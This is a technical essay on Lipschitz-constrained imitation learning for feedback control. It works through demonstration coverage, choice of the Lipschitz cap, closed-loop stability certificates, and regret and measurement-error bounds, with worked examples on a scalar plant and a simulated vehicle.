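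On the scalar plant, each step under the expert leaves about 39 per cent of the previous deviation. If the starting states fill the interval from −2 to 2, every trajectory is within 0.78 of the target after one step and within 0.31 after two. If an engineer records 100 trajectories of ten states each, about 940 of the 1,000 states lie within 0.78 of the target. The other 60 or so are all starting states, and they are the only data on the remaining 61 per cent of the interval. Longer recordings add no states there. This is why the proof counts trajectories instead of recorded states, and why Al Makdah and colleagues remark that their bound becomes looser as T grows.

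The starting distribution matters even more than the number of trajectories. Reznikov and Saff give the example of a region made up of the interval from 0 to 1 and the isolated point 2. If random samples never fall on that point, the covering radius stays at 1 or more, however many samples there are. Similarly, if an expert always starts a vehicle from rest, more recordings won't cover high speeds that the vehicle never reaches under the expert's control.

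One remedy is to perturb the expert during the demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues give a guarantee for widely spread data. It requires the states at each later time step to have a density whose logarithm varies gently over a convex region, with few states near the region's border. They note that random exploration noise can produce such a spread when the actions can move the plant in every direction. The guarantee then needs only a small average error on the expert's states, rather than a small error everywhere in a ball.

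A learner also needs fewer demonstrations to imitate an expert that is smoother than a Lipschitz bound requires. In the family of problems that Simchowitz and colleagues constructed, the learner's average error can fall in proportion to N^(−s/k), where N is the number of demonstrations, k is the number of variables in the difficult part of the policy, and s measures the policy's smoothness. With k = 4, halving this error takes four times as many demonstrations if s = 2, but 16 times as many if s = 1, which corresponds to a Lipschitz bound alone (own calculation). This error is again an average over states the expert visits, so it can be small while the error at the edge is large.

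### Caps that are too loose or too tight

A larger α increases the term (α + α*)ρ because the policy can vary more between demonstrations. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that plain behaviour cloning allows policies to have arbitrarily large Lipschitz constants between training states. If demonstrations on the scalar plant are 0.1 apart, a policy with a Lipschitz bound of 50 can match all of them and still be wrong by 2.5 halfway between two. With a bound of 1, the largest error between them is 0.04 (own calculation).

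This is the worst policy that fits the data, and a training method may well find a better one. Al Makdah and colleagues report that in their experiments the learned policy matches the expert exactly whenever α exceeds α*. The constrained problem doesn't guarantee this with finitely many demonstrations, because many policies then fit the data perfectly.

A cap below α* leaves less room for swings but makes some training error unavoidable. Suppose demonstrations of the scalar expert extend to both ends of the interval from −r to r. The expert's actions at the two ends differ by 2α*r, while the learned policy's can differ by at most 2αr, so the error is at least (α* − α)r at one or both ends. The policy u = −αx, which best fits evenly spread demonstrations, has this error at both ends. If nearly all the demonstrations lie near one end, minimizing the squared loss fits that end closely, and the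 error at the other end approaches 2(α* − α)r.

Now take r = 2 and α* = 0.51. These are also the radius and the expert's Lipschitz constant in a vehicle experiment by Al Makdah and colleagues. With evenly spread demonstrations the bounds are as follows (own calculation):

| Cap α | Bound on ε | With ρ = 0.5 | With ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.51ρ | 5.26 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1.51ρ | 0.76 | 0.08 |
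| 0.51 | 1.02ρ | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.91ρ + 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.61ρ + 0.82 | 1.13 | 0.85 |

The expert's largest action on this interval is 1.02, so the policy u = 0 has a maximum error of 1.02. The guarantee for ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.1 is worse than that. More data would help little at α = 0.1, because the 0.82 doesn't depend on ρ.

The lowest bound is always at α = α* if ρ is less than r. Above α*, the bound is (α + α*)ρ, which rises with α. Below α*, it is

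(α + α*)ρ + (α* − α)r = α*(r + ρ) − α(r − ρ),

which falls as α rises towards α*. With noiseless demonstrations of this expert, tightening the cap below α* therefore never improves the guarantee. (If the outermost demonstrations stop a distance ρ short of the edge, the training error is only (α* − α)(r − ρ), and the condition becomes ρ < r/2. Even a sparse data set can meet it.)

This conclusion depends on the expert being equally steep everywhere. Suppose an expert has a slope of 0.1 except on a stretch of width 0.1, where the slope is 5. A cap of 1 causes a training error of about 0.2 at the ends of the stretch, so the bound is 6ρ + 0.2, compared with 10ρ at α = α* = 5. The tighter cap gives the better guarantee whenever ρ exceeds 0.05, half the width of the steep stretch (own derivation). When an expert is steep only in a small region, a cap at α* lets the learned policy be steep everywhere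 just to fit a few states.

### Noise, jumps and inconsistent experts

Real demonstrations contain errors. If each recorded action can differ from the expert's intended one by up to ν, a policy that fits the recordings perfectly may still have a training error of ν, and it may have to be very steep. On the scalar plant, two states 0.01 apart with action errors of up to 0.05 can have an apparent slope of 10.5. A cap near α* prevents the policy from fitting such slopes.

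Huang and colleagues proved that the error of Lipschitz interpolation tends to zero over the whole region as the samples fill it, provided the noise is bounded and independent and α is at least α*. With four state variables and uniformly distributed noise, their rate implies that halving the error takes about 32 times as many samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Without noise it would take 16 times as many, and the classical rate for Gaussian noise implies 64 times (own calculation). The rates assume independently drawn states, but successive states of a trajectory depend on each other.

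Noise increases the error under a loose cap, but it doesn't necessarily make a cap below α* better than one at α*. Suppose a learner estimates the scalar expert's gain from noisy data, and its estimates have a mean of 0.51 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The mean squared error of the gain is 0.090 without a cap, 0.045 with a cap of 0.51 and 0.052 with a cap of 0.4 (own calculation). A cap at α* removes the overestimates, but a lower cap also reduces estimates that were accurate.

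*Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* penalizes the policy for differences between neighbouring states instead of imposing a cap. It argues that the penalty reduces the learned policy's variance while controlling its bias, and that it bounds the local Lipschitz constant where data are dense. The argument for the bound starts from a finite average squared slope, which doesn't by itself limit the steepest slope. For example, |x|^0.75 has a finite average squared slope between −1 and 1, but its slope is unbounded near zero.

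An expert that switches abruptly has no finite α*, so the bound on ε is infinite. Suppose an expert steers −1 when an obstacle is slightly to the right and +1 when it is slightly to the left. A policy with Lipschitz constant at most α needs a band at least 2/α wide to switch between these actions, and somewhere in that band it steers straight ahead, at 0. Increasing α from 10 to 100 narrows the band from 0.2 to 0.02, but the largest error is still at least 1 (own calculation). The inequality for a single state remains useful away from the switch, where the nearest demonstration is on the same side and α* can be replaced by the expert's Lipschitz constant on that side.

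Demonstrations can also contain different actions for the same state, for example when a driver sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. No deterministic policy can match both actions, whatever its Lipschitz constant. If both are equally common, their average minimizes the squared loss, but it steers the car into the obstacle. Simchowitz and colleagues note that such data are the reason commonly given for using generative policies, including diffusion policies, which sample an action from a learned distribution.

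### Choosing α when α* is unknown

Al Makdah and colleagues could calculate α* in their examples, and they give no rule for choosing α without it. The obvious estimate is the largest slope between any two demonstrations,

α̂ = max over i ≠ j of ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖ / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖.

For noiseless data and a single action, α̂ is also the smallest cap that allows zero training error, so an engineer can find it by lowering α until the policy no longer fits the demonstrations. For the scalar linear expert, any two distinct demonstrations give α̂ = 0.51. In general, α̂ can't exceed α*, but it can be much smaller if no pair of demonstrations straddles the steepest part of the policy. Using α̂ in place of α* in the bound on ε can then give a false guarantee.

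Noise causes the opposite problem. It makes the estimate unbounded, because two nearly identical states can have clearly different recorded actions (*Lipschitz Optimisation for Lipschitz Interpolation*, 2017). If ν bounds the noise, subtracting 2ν from the numerator fixes this, but a ν that is too large makes the estimate too small. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) extends the correction to noise in the recorded states. It also gives a formula for the sample size. With 300 independent samples, one can be 95 per cent confident that the estimated limit fails on fewer than 1 per cent of new samples (own calculation from the formula). This is weak evidence about the steepest slope, which may occur in a tiny region.

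Finding this slope can take more data than covering the ball. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) analyses the worst case, in which a function reaches its steepest slope at a single point. With n variables, the probability of missing the true constant by more than a tolerance τ is at most 3 exp(−Nκτ^(2n−1)), where N is now the number of random samples and κ depends on n. With four variables, halving τ therefore takes 128 times as many samples for the same guarantee, while halving the covering radius takes about 16 times as many.

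An estimate below α* may still give a good policy. Huang and colleagues showed that Lipschitz interpolation converges to the true function even when a rule of this kind estimates its constant from the data. Their result holds as the amount of data goes to infinity, so it doesn't show that α̂ is a safe upper limit for a finite set of demonstrations.

The alternative is to choose α by its validation error. *Lipschitz Optimisation for Lipschitz Interpolation* selects the constant that gives the lowest prediction error on held-out data. This does not require knowing the noise level, but for a control policy the choice of validation data matters. If an engineer sets aside recorded states at random, each will usually have close neighbours from the same trajectory in the training set, and most will lie near the target. In the example of 100 trajectories, 94 per cent of the validation states would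 come from the inner 39 per cent of the interval. Setting aside whole trajectories and scoring their starting states separately gives a better test of how α affects the error near the edge.

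## Stability of the closed loop

A Lipschitz cap limits how strongly a policy reacts, but not in which direction. On the scalar plant x' = 0.9x + u, the policies u = −0.51x and u = 0.51x both have a Lipschitz constant of 0.51. The first reduces a deviation to about 39 per cent of its size at each step, while the second multiplies it by 1.41, so that a deviation of 0.01 exceeds 1 after 14 steps (own calculation).

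A policy can fit the demonstrations and still be unstable if they leave some direction unexplored. *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning* (Tu, Robey et al., 2021) gives an example with two state variables that double at every step unless the policy cancels them. The expert's policy is u = −2x in both. If every demonstration starts with a deviation in the first variable only, a policy that cancels the first variable and ignores the second fits the data perfectly. Its Lipschitz constant is 2, the same as the expert's, so a cap at α* allows it. But if the system starts with a deviation in the second variable, that deviation doubles at every step.

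In this example, only one in m starts involves the second variable, where m is also the number of demonstrations. For large m, there is about a 37 per cent chance that none of the demonstrations involves it. If none of 1,000 demonstrations does, this policy's expected action error, summed over 20 steps, is at least about 4,200 (own calculation from their formula).

### A guarantee built on the expert's stability

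Al Makdah and colleagues prove a guarantee (Theorem III.3) by treating the learned policy as the expert's policy plus an error. Suppose each step under the expert shrinks the state's distance from the target to at most a fraction c < 1 of its previous value. When the learned policy acts on a false reading, its action differs from the expert's action at the true state by at most αζ + ε, where αζ comes from the false reading and ε from imperfect learning.

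Let b be the plant's sensitivity to its input, the largest ratio of change in the next state to change in the action. Then

‖next state‖ ≤ c‖x‖ + b(αζ + ε).

A state inside the ball of radius r therefore stays inside it if

αζ + ε ≤ (1 − c)r/b.

Applying the inequality t times gives

‖xₜ‖ ≤ cᵗ‖x₀‖ + b(αζ + ε)(1 − cᵗ)/(1 − c).

The first term decays to zero, and the state settles in a smaller ball of radius b(αζ + ε)/(1 − c). The condition above is equivalent to this radius being at most r. Even with perfect sensors (ζ = 0), the state isn't guaranteed to reach the target, because the learning error leaves a radius of bε/(1 − c). The cap must again hold up to a distance of r + ζ from the target.

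The theorem also bounds the distance between the learned trajectory and the expert's trajectory from the same starting point. One bound sums the errors made so far, multiplying each by the Lipschitz constant of the expert's loop once for every later step. This bound is useful early on, but it grows exponentially if the constant exceeds 1. A second bound adds the two trajectories' distances from the target, and it levels off at the radius of the smaller ball. The distance between the trajectories cannot exceed 2r, because both stay in the ball.

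### The assumptions, and which ones a learner can check

Al Makdah and colleagues derive c from the expert's optimality. Their assumptions are:

- The plant rests at the target when the action is zero, its next state changes at a bounded rate with the state and the action, and some Lipschitz policy brings it to the target exponentially fast.
- The stage cost is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount μ in every direction. It is zero only at the target with zero action.
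- The expert's policy is Lipschitz and minimises the discounted cost, with a discount factor γ close enough to 1.
- The optimal cost V* lies between κ₁‖x‖² and κ₂‖x‖², with κ₂ less than κ₁ + μ/2 and κ₁ above a limit that depends on the stage cost and α*.

Each step costs at least μ‖x‖²/2. Since V*(x) is the cost of this step plus γ times the cost from the next state, the remaining cost satisfies

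V*(next state) ≤ (1 − μ/(2κ₂)) V*(x)/γ.

Converting costs back to distances gives c² = (κ₂/κ₁)(1 − μ/(2κ₂))/γ. The discount factor must be near 1 because the expression is divided by γ. An expert who gives little weight to later costs may be optimal without bringing the state back.

The learner knows r and α and may know ζ from the sensor's specification. It doesn't know the plant or the cost, so it can't calculate μ, κ₁, κ₂ or b. Al Makdah and colleagues therefore say that using the theorem to set a target for ε requires more information about the system and the task. The demonstrations give some evidence about c, because an engineer can compare the lengths of successive recorded states. They give almost none about b, because estimating it requires trying different actions from the same state, and the expert takes only one action in each state.

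Requiring c to be below 1 is also stronger than requiring stability. The condition fails in Al Makdah and colleagues' four-variable vehicle experiment, where the action changes only the velocities and each position moves by a tenth of its velocity per step. From a position of 1 and a velocity of 0.1, the state is 1.005 from the target and the next position is 1.01, whatever the policy does. No expert can shrink the Euclidean distance at that step, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover this vehicle (own calculation), although the loop can still be stable. For any stable linear loop, some quadratic measure of distance shrinks at every step, so the same argument works if an ellipsoid replaces the ball.

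### Why a tighter cap can shrink the certified margin

For the scalar plant, b = 1 and V* = 1.46x², so the theorem's formula gives c = 0.59, while the expert's true contraction factor is 0.39. The formula is looser because it includes the cost of the deviation but not the cost of the expert's effort. For r = 2 and ζ = 0.5, the limit on αζ + ε is 0.82 using the formula's c and 1.22 using the true factor.

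With the Lipschitz bound α set to α* = 0.51 and a policy that copies the expert exactly, the sum αζ + ε is 0.255. With α = 0.1, the policy with the smallest worst-case error is u = −0.1x. The term αζ falls to 0.05, but ε rises to 0.41 × 2 = 0.82, so the sum is 0.87. This exceeds the theorem's limit of 0.82, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the closed loop is stable.

Below α*, lowering the cap by 0.1 reduces αζ by 0.05 but increases ε by 0.2. Lowering the cap therefore reduces the certified margin whenever r is larger than ζ, which it nearly always is. The table compares the settling radius from the theorem's argument, using the more favourable c = 0.39, with the true worst case for u = −αx (own calculation).

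| Cap α | αζ | ε | αζ + ε | Certified radius | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.255 | 0 | 0.255 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 1.18 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 1.43 | 0.25 |

The certified radius more than triples as the cap tightens, while the true radius falls. The certificate ranks the policies in the wrong order because ε is the largest error anywhere in the ball. The policy u = −0.1x differs from the expert by 0.82 at x = 2 but by only 0.04 at x = 0.1, yet the theorem allows for an error of up to 0.82 at every state, including states near the target.

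A bound on the policy error that shrinks with the state avoids this. If the learned and expert actions differ by at most η‖x‖ and c + bη is below 1, the loop contracts by the factor c + bη and settles within bαζ/(1 − c − bη) of the target. With c = 0.39 and η = 0.41, this radius is 0.25, which equals the true value (own derivation). Such a bound is possible only if the two policies agree at the target. A policy with an offset there, like the one fitted to one-sided demonstrations, still needs a constant term in the bound.

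### Errors measured only on the expert's path

Theorem III.3 requires a small error everywhere in the ball, but training controls the error only at the states the expert visited. Researchers use incremental stability to close this gap. A loop is incrementally stable if two trajectories with different starting states approach each other, and if small differences in their inputs cause only small differences between the trajectories. This property compares trajectories with one another as well as with the target.

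Lipschitz bounds on the plant and the policy don't by themselves guarantee closed-loop stability. Tu and colleagues note that such bounds allow the distance between two trajectories to grow exponentially with time. For the scalar plant and a policy with a Lipschitz constant capped at 0.51, the distance can grow by a factor of at most 0.9 + 0.51 = 1.41 per step, which compounds to nearly 1,000 over 20 steps. Under the expert, however, the loop shrinks past errors, so a constant action error of e moves the state by at most 1.64e (own calculation).

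Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *TaSIL*, replace the ball with a narrow tube of radius G around the expert's trajectory. They show that if the expert's closed loop turns an action error of e into a state error of at most ge, and the learned policy differs from the expert by at most G/g throughout the tube, the learned trajectory stays inside it. The demonstrations lie on the tube's centre line, so the learner has to limit both the policy's error there and how fast that error grows away from the line.

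Let e₀ be the largest error on the centre line and s the largest difference in slope between the two policies. The error at the tube's edge is at most e₀ + sG, and solving for G gives

G = ge₀/(1 − gs), provided gs is below 1.

On the scalar plant, g = 1.64, so s must be below 0.61. If we know only that the learned policy's slope is capped at α and the expert's at α* = 0.51, the two slopes can differ by as much as α + 0.51. This argument therefore guarantees stability only if α is below 0.1 (own derivation).

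Pfrommer and colleagues instead add a training term that penalises differences between the derivatives of the learned policy and those of the expert. When the expert can't supply derivatives directly, a variant estimates them from the expert's actions at slightly shifted states. They report significant improvements on simulated robots, including on tasks where ordinary behaviour cloning failed. The method needs information that a plain set of recordings doesn't contain.

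Ordinary behaviour cloning with a Lipschitz policy is provably enough to imitate some very robust experts. For these experts, an action error of e moves the state by at most a constant times e^(1+q), with q positive, so small errors have almost no effect on the state. A smaller Lipschitz bound widens the range of errors that the guarantee covers, and with q = 1, halving the bound doubles this range. The bound must also hold for the expert, so capping the learned policy's Lipschitz constant below α* gains nothing.

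This case is rare in control because, on most plants, a small change in the action causes a proportional change in the next state, which is enough to violate the condition. The scalar plant violates it everywhere because x' contains u itself (own derivation).

### Requiring the learned loop to be stable

Tu and colleagues impose stability on the learned loop directly. Their measure of incremental stability has an exponent a, which is 1 if trajectories approach each other exponentially fast and larger if they slow down as they get close. Their bound on the number of demonstrations for behaviour cloning, restricted to policies that satisfy this measure, grows as T^(2a(1 − 1/a²))/E^(2a), where T is the number of steps and E is the tolerated action error summed along the learned trajectory. With a = 1, the number doesn't grow with T, and halving E quadruples it. With a = 2, doubling T multiplies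 it by eight and halving E multiplies it by 16 (my calculation from their formula).

The researchers tested this on a simulated system with ten state variables and an adjustable restoring force. Each policy learned from 250 demonstrations of 100 steps. The researchers knew a function that certified the expert's stability, and they added a penalty to the training loss when the learned loop violated that function's conditions. In the most stable setting, the penalty reduced the median distance between the learned and expert final states from 0.335 to 0.149, but it did not improve the average action error along the trajectory. In the least stable setting, the median distance fell only from 2.067 to 1.899, which is within the spread between runs.

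The penalty is also hard to apply, because the certificate must hold throughout a region and engineers seldom have one for the expert. Tu and colleagues left the penalty out of their experiments with a four-legged robot. In a linear test, it had helped only slightly, and only when the expert was nearly unstable and data were scarce. Their counterexample with the doubling variables proves that some restriction is necessary in the worst case, but their experiments suggest that many learned policies stabilise the plant without one.

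### Smooth policies can still compound errors

Smoothness of the learner doesn't prevent exponential growth of errors. Simchowitz and colleagues, whose lower bound for smooth policies appeared in the first section, build it on pairs of linear plants. With their parameter set to 0.4, one pair has state variables p and q, actions u and v, and the dynamics

Plant A has the dynamics p' = 1.4p + 0.6q + u and q' = −0.6p + 0.2q + v. Plant B has the dynamics p' = −0.9p + 0.6q + u and q' = 0.2q + v.

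Both plants are stable when the actions are zero. The expert for plant A uses u = −1.4p − 0.6q and v = 0.6p. The expert for plant B uses u = 0.9p − 0.6q and v = 0. In both cases, after one step p is zero and q is a fifth of its previous value.

If every demonstration starts with p = 0, both experts choose u = −0.6q and v = 0, and the recordings are identical. A linear policy that matches them has u = kp − 0.6q, but the data don't determine k. Each step then multiplies a small deviation in p by 1.4 + k on plant A and by k − 0.9 on plant B. These factors differ by 2.3, so they can't both lie between −1 and 1. The best compromise, k = −0.25, makes the deviation 1.15 times larger at each step on either plant, and about 66 times larger after 30 steps (own calculation).

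A cap on the policy's Lipschitz constant determines k, and the resulting value may be a poor one. The smallest constant that still fits these demonstrations is 0.6, which requires k = 0. The deviation in p on plant A then grows by 40 per cent per step, even though the policy's constant is much smaller than the 1.62 of plant A's expert. Under a tighter cap α, a policy that ignores p becomes u = −αq. This policy stabilises plant A only when α falls below about 0.067, by which point it reproduces only a ninth of the expert's response (own calculation).

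In the full construction, the learner also has to copy a curved function in another part of the state space, and the unavoidable error there causes the first small deviation in p. Near the target, a smooth policy is almost linear, so the argument about k applies to it. The extra cost can grow until it reaches the ceiling in the lower bound, which is higher for flatter and smoother policies. This doesn't prove that those policies do worse, because the theorem gives only a lower bound, but it shows that flatness doesn't prevent the extra cost from growing.

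Policies that are not smooth functions of the current state can escape this particular construction. A policy with memory could identify which plant it controls by comparing a predicted step with the observed one. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, an ordinary behaviour-cloning policy performed worse in closed loop as training progressed, although its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Policies that generated several actions at once and carried them out without feedback (action chunking) avoided the exponential growth.

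*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* attributes the benefit of action chunking to the stability of the plant. During a chunk, the plant runs without feedback from the learned policy, so a stable plant damps earlier errors before the next measurement. Many robots have a fast inner controller that tracks position commands, and the robot and this controller together act as a stable plant for the policy to control.

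Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the plant is unstable, any algorithm that learns only from recordings of the expert has exponential error in the worst case. The extra loss can double with every step until it reaches a fixed ceiling, even for policies with memory or randomness. Their construction needs many state variables, at least 43 for a task of 100 steps (own calculation from their condition), and they mention that several strategies work on one unstable plant with a single variable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection* proposes adding noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations, so that the learner sees how the expert recovers. Noise of a fixed size is enough in the analysis, and on a simulated running robot this method performed about as well as methods that repeatedly query the expert.

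### Certificates that use a model of the plant

Simchowitz and colleagues point out that if the dynamics were known, a learner could search only among policies that stabilise the plant, although the search might be slow.

The simplest test that uses a model is the small-gain condition. The plant's gain is the largest factor by which it can amplify a sequence of actions into a sequence of states, and the loop is stable if this gain times the policy's Lipschitz constant is below 1. The scalar plant has a gain of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so any policy with a constant below 0.1 gives a stable loop, whatever the sign of its response. The expert's own policy, with a constant of 0.51, fails the test although its loop is very stable. A plant that is unstable on its own has infinite gain, so no cap on the policy's constant can satisfy the condition.

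An engineer can also apply the same condition to the expert's loop, treating the learned policy's error as the feedback. On the scalar plant, this loop has a gain of 1.64, so the error can have a slope of up to 0.61. The test accepts the expert and every flatter policy of the form u = −kx with k between 0 and 0.51.

A more precise approach is to find a Lyapunov function, an energy function that decreases at every step of the learned loop. For a linear plant and policy, candidates have the form xᵀPx, where P is a positive definite matrix. With a suitable choice of variables, the decrease condition becomes a linear matrix inequality, which standard solvers can handle. *On Imitation Learning of Linear Control Policies* (2021) uses such inequalities to enforce stability and robustness while fitting the policy to demonstrations.

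In *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Yin, Seiler and colleagues (2020) extend the idea to neural network policies on linear plants. They describe each activation by a quadratic inequality, much as the semidefinite Lipschitz bound does, and combine these inequalities with the condition that the energy falls. The inequalities are local, so they only need to hold over a limited range of inputs.

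Whether a bound on the policy proves stability can depend on the range of states it covers. For example, suppose the plant x' = 1.2x + u uses the policy u = −tanh(x). Over all inputs, tanh(x) lies between 0 and x, so each step multiplies x by a factor between 0.2 and 1.2, and this bound doesn't guarantee that x shrinks. When x is between −1 and 1, the magnitude of tanh(x) is at least 0.76|x|, so the factor is between 0.2 and 0.44 and every state in that interval approaches the target. The same argument works for wider intervals until the endpoints are just short of ±5, beyond which the loop diverges (own calculation).

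The next table applies these tests to linear policies u = −kx on the scalar plant (own calculation). The first three rows show stability with accurate readings, and the others show whether the state stays between −2 and 2 when readings can be wrong by up to 0.5.

| Test | Range of k it accepts | True range |
|---|---|---|
| Small gain, plant alone | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 1.9 |
| Small gain, expert's loop | −0.1 to 1.12 | −0.1 to 1.9 |
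| Energy function | −0.1 to 1.9 | −0.1 to 1.9 |
| Theorem III.3 with c = 0.59 | 0.14 to 0.74 | −0.08 to 1.52 |
| Theorem III.3 with c = 0.39 | −0.08 to 0.90 | −0.08 to 1.52 |

The energy function test is exact here because the loop is linear. For a neural network, the method of Yin and colleagues can fail to certify a stable loop, because its inequalities also allow activation behaviour that the network never produces. The method also assumes linear plant dynamics, and errors in the model can invalidate the result unless the analysis includes them.

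If the learned closed loop is certified to shrink distances by a factor d below 1, the state settles within bαζ/(1 − d) under false readings. This bound does not depend on the imitation error ε. Tightening the Lipschitz cap reduces the numerator but also changes d, and a plant that is unstable on its own needs some minimum gain to keep d below 1.

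## Cost with and without perturbed measurements

Two policies that both keep the state inside the ball can still differ widely in cost. In Theorem III.6, Al Makdah and colleagues bound this cost in two parts, the regret R with accurate measurements and the deterioration S with perturbed ones. The theorem assumes ε ≤ (1 − c)r/b, as Theorem III.3 does, because neither quantity has a useful bound if the state can leave the ball.

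### From policy error to regret

Let x be the current state, y the next state under the learned policy and y* the next state under the expert. A policy's cost is the charge for the current step plus γ times the cost from the next state. The extra cost of the learned policy therefore splits into three parts:

V(π̂, x) − V*(x) = [c(x, π̂(x)) − c(x, π*(x))] + γ[V*(y) − V*(y*)] + γ[V(π̂, y) − V*(y)].

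The first bracket is the extra cost of this step's action. The second is the extra cost of arriving at y instead of y* if the expert takes over from there. The third is the learned policy's extra cost from y onwards, which is at most R because y is still in the ball. If G is the largest possible sum of the first two brackets, then R ≤ G + γR, so R ≤ G/(1 − γ).

The proof bounds the first bracket using the gradient of the stage cost, which is zero at the target and changes at a rate of at most λ. A state in the ball is at most r from the target, and the action has size at most Ar, where A is the larger of α and α*, so the gradient has size at most λr√(1 + A²). An action error of size ε therefore adds at most λr√(1 + A²)ε + ½λε² to the stage cost.

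For the second bracket, the states y and y* are at most bε apart, where b is the plant's sensitivity to its input. Suppose that the expert's loop shrinks such a gap to at most Cβᵗ of its size after t steps. The state itself also approaches the target at this rate, which flattens the slope of the cost, so the effect on the charge at step t shrinks as C²β²ᵗ. With discounting, these effects add up to

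Θ = C²/(1 − γβ²),

which measures how long a displacement of the state goes on costing money. Putting the pieces together gives the first half of the theorem:

R ≤ λ/(1 − γ) · [(1 + γΘb) r√(1 + A²) ε + ½(1 + γΘb²√(1 + α*²)) ε²].

Every term contains ε, so the bound falls to zero as the learned policy approaches the expert's. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning Robust Feedback Policies from Demonstrations* (Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti, 2021), gives a simpler bound, R ≤ (ℓ + γvb)ε/(1 − γ), where ℓ and v are the Lipschitz constants of the stage cost and of V*. The later version works out these constants in terms of λ, r, α* and the stability of the loop.

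The proof needs a small correction because its lemma about V* only partly accounts for how the policy's action changes with the state. Under the policy u = −kx, for example, the stage cost x² + u² becomes (1 + k²)x². Its slope is 2(1 + k²)|x|, but the lemma gives a bound of only 2√(1 + k²)|x|. Multiplying Θ by √(1 + α*²) corrects the regret bound (own derivation). For α* = 0.51 this raises Θ by 12 per cent, and all figures below include the correction.

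### Why the regret bound is so large

For the scalar plant, λ = 2, b = 1, C = 1 and β = 0.39. With starting states between −1 and 1, the policy u = −0.2x has a learning error of 0.31. The theorem bounds its regret by 17.4, while its true regret is 0.40. Even the policy u = 0 has a regret of only 2.23, so the bound doesn't help in choosing between the two policies.

The excess is a factor of about 43 and has two sources (own derivation). The first is that the proof bounds the loss at every step by the worst one-step loss, which occurs at the edge of the ball. This gives the factor 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and would be 100 for γ = 0.99. Under u = −0.2x, however, the state moves towards the target and the action error shrinks with it, so the losses add up to only 1.8 times the first one. The bound is therefore too large by a factor of 10/1.8 ≈ 5.6 from this source.

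The remaining factor of 7.8 arises because the proof doesn't use the expert's optimality. The expert's action minimises the current step's cost plus the discounted cost from the next state, so a small departure in either direction raises this sum in proportion to the square of the departure. On the scalar plant, an action error of e at one step raises it by exactly 2.31e². The theorem's bound instead contains a term proportional to ε, which dominates when ε is small.

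If a policy has an offset at the target, its error doesn't fade as the state settles, so its losses recur at every step and some factor like 1/(1 − γ) is unavoidable.

With finite data, the regret bound also depends on how densely the demonstrations cover the ball. Al Makdah and colleagues describe the tradeoff for an unlimited number of demonstrations, where a cap above α* lets the learner recover the expert exactly. If the covering radius is instead 0.05 and the policy fits every demonstration, the regret bound on the scalar plant is about 2.6 at α = α* and 4.8 at α = 1 (own calculation). Above α*, both bounds rise with α, so the theorem gives no reason to choose a looser cap there. The two bounds move in opposite directions only below α*.

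### From false readings to deterioration

The argument for S follows the same steps, except that it compares the learned policy with itself. A false reading of size at most ζ changes the action by at most αζ, and this takes the place of ε. The steps in the appendix by Al Makdah and colleagues give

S ≤ λ/(1 − γ) · [(1 + γΘb) r α√(1 + α²) ζ + ½(1 + γΘb²√(1 + α²)) α²ζ²].

Here Θ describes the learned policy's loop instead of the expert's, and the repair multiplies Θ by √(1 + α²). The lemma also assumes that the learned policy's action at the target is zero, which may not hold if the policy was fitted to one-sided demonstrations.

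The theorem as printed in the preprint has λα/(1 − γ) in front of the bracket, but no step of the proof produces the extra α. When α is below 1, this factor makes the stated bound smaller, and therefore stronger, than the proved one (ten times smaller at α = 0.1).

The printed bound can fail. One counterexample uses the scalar plant with starting states between −1 and 1, measurement errors of up to 0.2, and the policy u = −0.15x, which meets the theorem's conditions. The printed formula limits the cost increase to 0.26, but if the state starts at 1 and every reading is too low by 0.2, the cost rises by 0.32, from 2.07 to 2.39. Removing the leading α raises the limit to 1.75, well above this increase (own calculation).

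Neither formula is linear in the policy's Lipschitz constant, although the accompanying text describes the bound that way. The first term of the proved bound grows as α√(1 + α²) when Θ is held fixed. Doubling α from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly doubles this factor, but doubling it from 1 to 2 multiplies it by 3.2, and from 5 to 10 by almost 4. The repair adds further growth at large α. The description fits the earlier version of the paper, and may have been left over from that version. The bound there was (ℓ + γvb)αζ/(1 − γ), where v is instead the Lipschitz constant of the learned policy's own cost. These points concern the preprint; Al Makdah and colleagues published the paper in the *IEEE Open Journal of Control Systems* in 2022.

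In the deterioration bound, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is partly justified, because an attacker who can falsify every reading does damage at every step. For the scalar expert the exact deterioration is

S = 2.31(α*ζ)²/(1 − γ),

or 0.24 for ζ = 0.2. It doesn't depend on the starting state. For any linear-quadratic expert, a false reading adds a charge that depends only on the square of the resulting action error, for the same reason that small departures from an optimal action cost little. The proved bound for this expert is 5.22.

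### The vehicle experiment

Al Makdah and colleagues tested the framework on a simulated vehicle whose four state variables are its position and velocity along each of two axes. The two actions change the velocities, and the time step is 0.1. The vehicle follows a reference trajectory. A separate precomputed input generates the reference motion, and the policy acts on the difference between the measured state and the reference. The expert is a linear-quadratic regulator with a Lipschitz constant of 0.51. The discount factor is 0.82, so a penalty ten steps ahead keeps about 14 per cent of its weight.

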